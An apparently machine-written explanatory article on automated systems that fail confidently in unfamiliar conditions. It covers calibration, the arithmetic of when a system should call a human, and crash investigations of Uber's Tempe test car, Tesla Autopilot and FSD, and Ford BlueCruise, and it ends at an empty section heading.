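# Deployed automated systems that failed confidently in novel conditions

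## Confidence, unfamiliar conditions and systems that call for help

An automated system turns measurements, images or text into decisions or actions without waiting for a person. Its builders rely on a finite amount of training data, rules and tests, so in use the system eventually meets a novel condition, a situation that was absent or rare in that material. Some systems then stop or ask for help. A confident failure occurs when a system instead gives a wrong output or takes a wrong action, either with high confidence or without warning.

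In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Many proposals for safer automation rely on the system to call a human in time. Whether it can do so depends on how it estimates its own reliability and how that estimate changes in unfamiliar conditions.

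### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability or score that a system attaches to its own output. An image classifier typically assigns each available label a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured a language model's confidence in two ways, as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer and as the certainty it expressed in words in a separate pass. The certainty expressed in words was a worse predictor of whether the answer was right.

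Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to a thousand cases, about 900 of them will be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Zero is the best possible score. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, caution that the choice of bins affects the result, especially when the test set is small.

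A model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to all its correct answers and 0.97 to all its wrong ones. If wrong answers are common, the scores are badly calibrated, yet a cut-off at 0.98 would separate right from wrong perfectly. A system that only has to decide whether to call for help can therefore manage with inexact scores, provided that they fall on the correct side of the cut-off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about models that can decline to answer.

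### How conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome of interest, both p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), what a given input implies about the outcome, can change. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, call a change in p(x) covariate shift and a change in p(y | x) concept shift.

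Hospitals see both kinds of shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural clinics, so its models no longer fit its patients well, though a given set of symptoms may still mean what it did before. The paper also describes a sepsis-alert model that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A temperature of 39°C had a different significance in April than in January, even though the reading was the same. The mix of patients had changed as well, and real shifts often combine the two in this way.

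A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system in use and raises an alarm when its inputs or outputs look wrong. One type, the out-of-distribution detector, scores how much an input differs from the training data. It may well flag an unusual patient, but it can't detect that a familiar input has acquired a new meaning. Evidence of that change has to come from outcomes, which can arrive too late to help the person concerned.

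Predictions can also be uncertain when an input resembles the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar training examples had different outcomes, from novelty, where an input lies far from all the training examples. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each outcome given an input, p(y | x), but not how likely the input itself is, p(x). Its confidence score can therefore reflect ambiguity but stay high on a novel input.

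For the same reason, a calibration figure measured before release holds only for data like those in the test. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by one number, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a held-back sample. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when researchers tuned satellite image classifiers this way on clean images, one model's calibration error on heavily clouded images went from 0.400 to 0.403. Newer models may do better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar data and keep their calibration better than older ones when the data change. Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight tasks, found that improvements in calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

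### When a system should call a human

Self-triggered escalation means that a system stops, abstains or calls a human because its own confidence is low. A simple rule fixes how low. Let L be the loss from an error, c the cost of a call, and p the probability that the system is right. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it calls, the cost is c. Calling is the better choice when

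(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

The rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues set the cost of an error to 1, so under the rule a classifier should decline whenever its top probability is at or below 1 − c.

If c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A system might report a confidence of 0.99 in every case but, because conditions have changed, be right only 60% of the time. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.2 from acting alone, well below c, so the system never calls. Its actual expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 per case, compared with 1 if it called every time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.39, about the size of the calibration error in the clouded satellite images.

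The rule in this example is sound, but the number fed into it is wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows formally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals once the probabilities contain errors. Underconfidence costs money too. A system that reports 0.90 but is right 99% of the time will call for help in every case and lose 1 each time, when acting alone would have lost 0.2 on average.

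The same arithmetic appears in proposals for testing language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With t = 0.95, the penalty is 19. These scores match the example above when outcomes are measured relative to a call, since a correct action is 1 unit better than calling and an error is 19 units worse.

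The rule assumes that whoever takes the call responds correctly. If that person errs with probability h, the expected loss from a call is c + hL and the threshold drops to 1 − c/L − h. With h = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. h may be much higher for someone who has two seconds to understand an emergency. If h is 0.95 or more, no call is worth making in this example, however low the system's confidence.

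False alarms also limit the usefulness of systems that call for help. When danger is rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate (the share of harmless situations in which it raises an alarm) can raise too many alarms to be worthwhile. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, the system would certainly fail in it, and a monitor catches 90% of such situations with a false alarm rate of 1%. Over 10,000 situations, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. If each call counts as a loss of 1 and each error as a loss of 20, the calls add up to about 101, while the errors prevented are worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The monitor is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 112 times as bad as a call. Designers who mute or delay alarms often do so because of this imbalance, though a fatal crash exceeds that threshold by any reasonable accounting.

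An automated system that cannot continue operating may pass control to a person, which is called a handover. An automated vehicle may instead perform a fallback manoeuvre, in which it reaches a safe state by itself, such as by pulling over. Engineers also try to prevent these situations by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design the vehicle. A vehicle can still meet a novel condition inside that domain, because a list of permitted roads and weather cannot cover everything that might appear on the road.

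### What "confident" can mean

People call a system confident when it gives its output a high numerical score, when it gives no warning, or when it keeps acting without interruption. Any of these can be true without the others. A car can hold its speed while its classifier's score drops sharply, if nobody connected the score to the brakes. A system made of fixed rules may not compute a score at all, and a machine can turn on a warning light while operating exactly as before.

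Public records usually show only whether a system gave a warning and what it did. The NTSB's published log for the Tempe car lists speeds, object labels and predicted paths, but no confidence scores. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes crash data that identify the vehicle and the road surface and include a narrative. Companies may ask the agency to withhold from the public the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, all of which would help an outsider work out whether the vehicle had met something unfamiliar.

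Better recorders are coming, but they will mainly capture the same two facts. UN News (2026) reported in June on international rules that require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, likens the device to an aircraft's black box and says it logs whether the automation was in control, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it asked the user to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* also lists exits from the operational design domain, and vehicle dynamics and sensor information around a collision. Investigators could learn a good deal from such records, but not how sure the software was. Where no confidence score is public, the accurate description is that the system gave no warning.

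### Questions to put to each case

Whether a system could have called for help in time breaks down into four questions.

1. Was the unfamiliar condition visible in the data the system had? If no sensor or record captured it, neither a better score nor a monitor reading the same data would have helped. A change in what the inputs mean can fail this test even when every instrument is working.

2. Did any quantity the system computed register the condition? A falling confidence score would count. So would a label that keeps changing, sensors that contradict one another, or disagreement among several models given the same input.

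3. Was that quantity connected to a trigger? A number in a log file protects no one. In language models, Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of a working connection: when they strengthened the internal signal for high confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it abstained less often, and when they suppressed the signal it abstained more. The connection cannot be taken for granted, however. They left another model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when given the option.

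4. Could whoever received the call act in time? Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, is the case that makes this question unavoidable. Its automation did detect a problem and hand control to the crew.

### Kinds of evidence

Crash investigations come closest to answering all four questions, because investigators can obtain logs and video and interview the engineers. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame, but it still depends on what a company recorded and chose to supply. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* on Tempe, for example, draws on a data summary and a sensor playback from Uber's test division. A single crash, however well documented, also doesn't show how often such failures happen.

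Company and regulatory filings cover many more events in much less depth. NHTSA publishes them essentially as submitted, and companies must file whether or not they have verified the information. Companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from the filings. Historical records, such as those on missile warning, cover failures with far higher stakes, but secrecy and time have left gaps that later testimony fills unevenly.

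Observational studies follow a system or its data through a real change. Fernández-Narro and colleagues trained models on hospital records from each year between 2008 and 2019, and found that performance fell into two periods, before and after a new system of diagnostic codes was introduced. This is an association, and other things in the hospital may have changed around the same time. Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers control what differs between runs. Theory can show why an effect should occur under stated assumptions. Neither guarantees the same result in the field. Roschewitz and colleagues used real shifts, such as a change of scanner, because findings on artificially corrupted images do not always hold in practice.

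A replay runs a detector on recorded data from a failure, or on a reconstruction of it. A successful replay shows that a usable signal existed, but not that the detector would have been practical to use, since one tuned with knowledge of the accident might sound constantly in ordinary traffic. The best evidence of practicality is the operating record of systems that do call for help, including how many calls they made and how people responded, although the companies that run these systems largely decide which figures to release.

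## Crash investigation: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She died at the scene. Software was driving, and one Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB used the car's logs and video to reconstruct what the software had computed and when, often to within a few tenths of a second.

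The car was inside its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it was meant to drive itself. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the tests, let the software drive only on routes the group had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. That night the road was dry and lit, and the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

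Jaywalking is common in cities, and it was a novel condition here only in the sense that the software's rules left it out. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them to expect this.

### The last six seconds

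The car had a roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and a set of cameras. This table summarizes the NTSB's log.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
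| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
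| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

For the first 4.1 of those 5.6 seconds, the software placed Herzberg outside the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as partly in the lane but standing still, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, towards the path the car planned to take. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer pass her that way, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

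The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to the pedestrian. The software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. The operator began to brake 0.7 seconds after the collision.

### Why the predictions failed

The software detected each object, tracked its position, calculated its speed and heading, and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on that label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would generally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict where the object might go.

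According to the NTSB, whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's history and treated the object as new. With no earlier positions to compare, the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The log has exact times for five label changes, and several more occurred between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as static, so it ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their measured movement if it continuously detected them as pedestrians. This did not help Herzberg, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

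Lost history explains only part of the failure. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed on "bicycle" and the software could accumulate a full second of positions, yet it kept predicting travel along the left lane. This was probably because the software assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving with the traffic. A wrong label could therefore cause a wrong prediction even when the label was stable.

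When the software changed the object's label, it tended to start treating a moving object as stationary, and for most of the approach it counted a stationary object in another lane as harmless. Its difficulty in identifying the object therefore lowered the danger it calculated, whereas a person watching the labels change would probably have become more cautious.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The second limit kept the ride smooth, but it meant the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

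The software then began what Uber called action suppression, in which it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had adopted the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car brake or swerve violently.

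After that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and start to slow gradually, but it would not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe. The second rule applied in Tempe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

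The concern about false alarms was legitimate, since needless hard braking can cause a crash. Before Tempe, the fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of a test car, though the NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

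The argument is weaker for delaying the alert than for delaying the brakes. Sounding a tone is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so under the rule for calling a human, it should require less certainty of danger. Frequent false tones would wear down an operator's attention, but Uber's design applied the same one-second delay to both the brakes and the alert.

The car had a working alert for its operator, which sounded when a sensor failed, when a system fault occurred (even one in data recording), and when the car was about to leave the mapped area. It did not sound when the system could not confidently identify an object. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later.

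### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to notice what the software missed. It required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, so she was looking down for nearly all the time the car's sensors were tracking Herzberg.

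The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's information. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and streaming-service records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

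Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two employees. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs after it installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, and it told investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to make the notes, and nobody else was in the car to notice if she stopped watching.

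Uber provided little supervision from outside the car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* states that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no standalone operational safety manager. The division prohibited hand-held phones and had a camera facing each operator, and it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the company could not document whether or when it had checked for phone use. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

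Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's software did not replace all of the Volvo system's functions.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It traced all of these to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, put more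 weight on the company. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions.

Human-factors expert Marc Green disputes the ranking. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the NTSB rightly described a loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many uneventful laps, then inexplicably blamed the operator for it. The board's own analysis gives him some support, since it described people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But streaming a programme is a deliberate act, not just a lapse of attention. Neither view excuses the design, which left a lone operator as the only safeguard in an emergency that the software could not resolve within its braking limits.

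The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Prosecutors filed no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Uber had left the business by then. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported that Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in 2020.

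### Uber's changes to the software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's tracking history after relabelling it, and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression in stages. The car could now brake to the permitted maximum even when that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The limit on how quickly braking could increase had risen from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach full permitted braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. A second employee returned to the front seat, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

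Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That counts against the original reason for the delay, but only weakly, because Uber had also changed other parts of the software and was testing at much lower speeds on a single short loop. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash, so not all of them were responses to it.

These changes corrected the specific errors that the logs had exposed, and the software might now better track an object that fits none of its categories. But none of the changes the NTSB listed makes the car alert its operator when the software cannot settle on a label for an object.

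### Whether the car could have called for help

The car's sensors detected the unfamiliar condition, but its software mishandled the data. Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until impact. The cameras were less useful because she became visible in the forward video only about 2 seconds before the collision. No sensor reported a fault during the trip.

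Changes in the software's labels also reflected the novel condition. They began 5.2 seconds before impact, when the label changed from "vehicle", based on radar, to "other", based on lidar. Without confidence scores, nobody outside Uber can tell how sure the classifier was of each label. The usefulness of the changes as a warning would have depended on how often labels changed in ordinary traffic, which the NTSB does not report. If they changed around every parked bicycle and roadside bin, an alarm based on them would have sounded all day.

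The system did not use that signal to trigger a response. The software treated a situation as an emergency only when it predicted a collision that gentle manoeuvres could not avoid, and the changes of label repeatedly disrupted that prediction. Once it recognised an emergency, action suppression used up most of the remaining time. Investigators would need to replay the data to determine whether an earlier alarm would have prevented the crash.

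### How much a single investigation can establish

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, issued two months after the crash, stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator and that, according to Uber, emergency braking was disabled while the car was under computer control. The final report used the full logs to correct this account, describing instead the one-second delay, the conditional braking and the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. A reader of the first report would have concluded that the car had no alarm for such an emergency, when it had one that sounded too late to help.

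Volvo's control modules recorded the car's motion separately, and the NTSB found their data consistent with Uber's logs. But the labels and predicted paths came from Uber alone, and the NTSB group that examined the automation included a manager from Uber and one from Volvo. The logs also don't show why the classifier never settled on "pedestrian". At one point the NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, and at another to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

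One person died in about 50,000 trips, but calculating the relevant failure rate would require the number of people who walked in front of the cars away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB did not report. Operators may also have prevented other collisions by taking over in earlier encounters.

Generalising to other companies is equally hard, because the Tempe logs cover only one version of one company's software. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB (2019) expressed concern about the safety culture of other developers testing automated vehicles, but a company can manage risk badly even if its software keeps an object's history.

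## Crash investigations: driver-assistance systems that gave no warning

Drivers of partially automated cars have a job similar to that of the operator Uber paid to supervise its experimental car in Tempe. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver must watch the road and take over when the software misses something. This would be safer if the software warned the driver when conditions exceeded its abilities, but in several fatal crashes it gave no warning or gave one too late to help.

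### Trucks crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's package of lane-keeping and cruise control, was on. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports that the car's data show no collision warning, no automatic braking and no action by the driver.

The car had a forward camera and a radar. Carmakers at that time designed automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, and Tesla had not built its software to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Tesla said that the trailer's white side was hard to see against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar filtered out objects that looked like overhead signs so that the car would not brake for signs. Whatever the sensors registered, the software did not identify an obstacle, so it produced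 no prediction that it could have marked as uncertain.

During the trip, Autopilot prompted the driver only about his hands. It measured force on the steering wheel and displayed a message, followed by a chime, if it detected none for too long. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected his hands for only 25 seconds. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017), the board blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and found that Tesla's design had let the car driver rely too heavily on the automation. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) closed a narrower inquiry into whether Autopilot and the emergency braking functioned as designed, without seeking a recall.

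On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 going about 69 mph hit another semitrailer crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver also died. He had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last 8 seconds. Tesla was by then using newer cameras and its own image software, but again the car neither warned the driver nor braked. The NTSB found that the software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or threat. Inconsistent detection might have served as a warning sign, like the changing labels in Tempe, but only if Tesla had connected it to an alarm.

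### Stationary cars at highway speed

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise ran into the backs of stationary cars at night, one at 75 mph in San Antonio on 24 February and the other at 72 mph in Philadelphia on 3 March. The crashes killed three people. Emergency braking is supposed to recognise the rear ends of cars, but these cars were not moving. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that either the drivers or the software had braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

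Part of the explanation is that above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars was designed not to slow for a detected vehicle unless the sensors had at some point registered it as moving. Ford told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, because at long range the software can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The hands-free mode nevertheless worked at up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual did not mention the restriction.

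Automatic emergency braking, the remaining backstop, had no such cut-off, but it required the maximum confidence score, 5 on a 0-to-5 scale, from the combined camera and radar data. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach sufficient confidence about a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The Philadelphia car saved its scores for the last two seconds, leaving a rare public record of a system's confidence during a fatal failure.

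| Seconds before impact | Combined camera and radar detection | Confidence (0 to 5) | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving vehicle 233 ft ahead, about 16 ft to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 49 ft ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle 26 ft ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | Impact | 0 | Requested within the last 0.2 seconds |

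The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The score was 0 for that real vehicle, 0 when the software detected no vehicle, and 0 for the car about to be hit. With two seconds of data, the log is too short to show how often the score rose above 0 in ordinary driving, and therefore whether a low score was informative. Even if it was, the design would have made little use of that information, because the score measured confidence that an object ahead was a hazard, and the software treated a low value as a reason not to brake. The published log has no score for confidence that the road was clear, although the car was in effect acting on that judgement.

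A still from the forward camera one second before impact shows the stopped car about 100 feet ahead, with what looks like a person beside it. The camera software never registered a threat, and the detection 0.4 seconds before impact probably came from radar alone. The moving car also checked its camera for blockages and found none. That was probably correct, but software can fail to interpret an image even when the lens is clear.

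Unlike Uber, Ford required less certainty for a warning than for emergency braking. But the software requested the warning no earlier than 0.2 seconds before impact, and the log does not show whether it reached the driver.

Ford's driver monitor, a camera that tracked the driver's eyes, failed with much higher confidence. In the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, it rated the driver attentive with high confidence. A still image shows her holding what looks like a phone in line with her view of the road, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. In San Antonio, the monitor sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact because the driver was looking away. He then looked at the navigation screen, with brief glances at the road. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the alert timer, and the monitor rated him attentive with medium to high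 confidence.

Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. That is compatible with the board's account that the conditions probably exceeded what the collision-avoidance systems could handle. The board still listed the automation's inability to detect the stationary car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. David Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

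Stopped cars in traffic lanes are common, but at highway speed they were a novel condition relative to the tests of the time. The US government's rating programme tested warnings for a stopped car at up to 45 mph and automatic braking at up to 25 mph. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to brake for stationary vehicles at up to 90 mph, including at night, and to avoid the collision at up to 62 mph. Braking could save lives even when it doesn't prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began emergency braking 146 feet away would hit at about 39 mph. It cited research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury was 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

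### Tesla's detector for degraded cameras

A carmaker can also build a runtime monitor that checks whether the sensors are still usable. Tesla built one in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. This degradation detection system is meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it does this in cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's system for automated steering and braking on city streets and highways.

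NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD began in October 2024 with four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it entered a second stage, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents for analysis. The second stage is the last investigative step before the agency decides how to proceed, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

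The alleged defect is that the detector fails to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

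If FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, it had no uncertain detection to report, which was also the problem at Williston. The detector could still have warned the driver, because it only had to recognise that the view was poor. But glare can make both fail at once, and they will tend to fail together if the detector relies on the same cameras as the driving software, as seems likely.

Radar could provide an independent check on the camera, and NHTSA has demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's radar probably detected the stopped car when its camera did not, but the Ford did not brake. This suggests that a second sensor helps only if the software responds when the sensors disagree.

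### The 2024 change to the alert

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. An update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026. The agency asked Tesla why it made these changes and requested any studies of their effect on drivers.

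Tesla may have wanted to make the alert less annoying. In the rule for calling a human, a silent yellow message lowers c, the burden of a call, but probably raises h, the chance that the driver fails to respond. Suppose the change halves c from 1 to 0.5, and an error counts as 20 on the same scale. If every alert is genuine, the change does more harm than good once drivers miss more than an extra 2.5% of alerts (0.5 ÷ 20). If only one alert in ten is genuine, the threshold rises to 25%.

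In the letter, NHTSA requests the figures needed to do this calculation with real data, including counts of true and false alarms for two versions of the detector. It also requests the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. The agency asks about "non-driver facing" alerts before each crash, which raises the possibility that a car recorded poor visibility without warning the driver. It also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility made the software miss more real problems.

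### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla told NHTSA that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, the company maintains that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique called direct photon-counting eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the inquiry's first stage (2026). In its July letter, NHTSA asks which cars have the technique and whether it would have helped in the crashes.

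Tesla has not always stressed these limits in public. The letter notes that small print on the company's website requires active supervision, but it also quotes posts from Tesla and Musk saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions", respectively. Drivers who believe such claims have less reason to watch for glare or dust themselves and will depend more on the alert.

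Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to finish answering eight of the 24 requests, including those on alert thresholds, individual crashes and the radar document. No recall or closing document appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the defect remains an allegation.

### Gaps in the record

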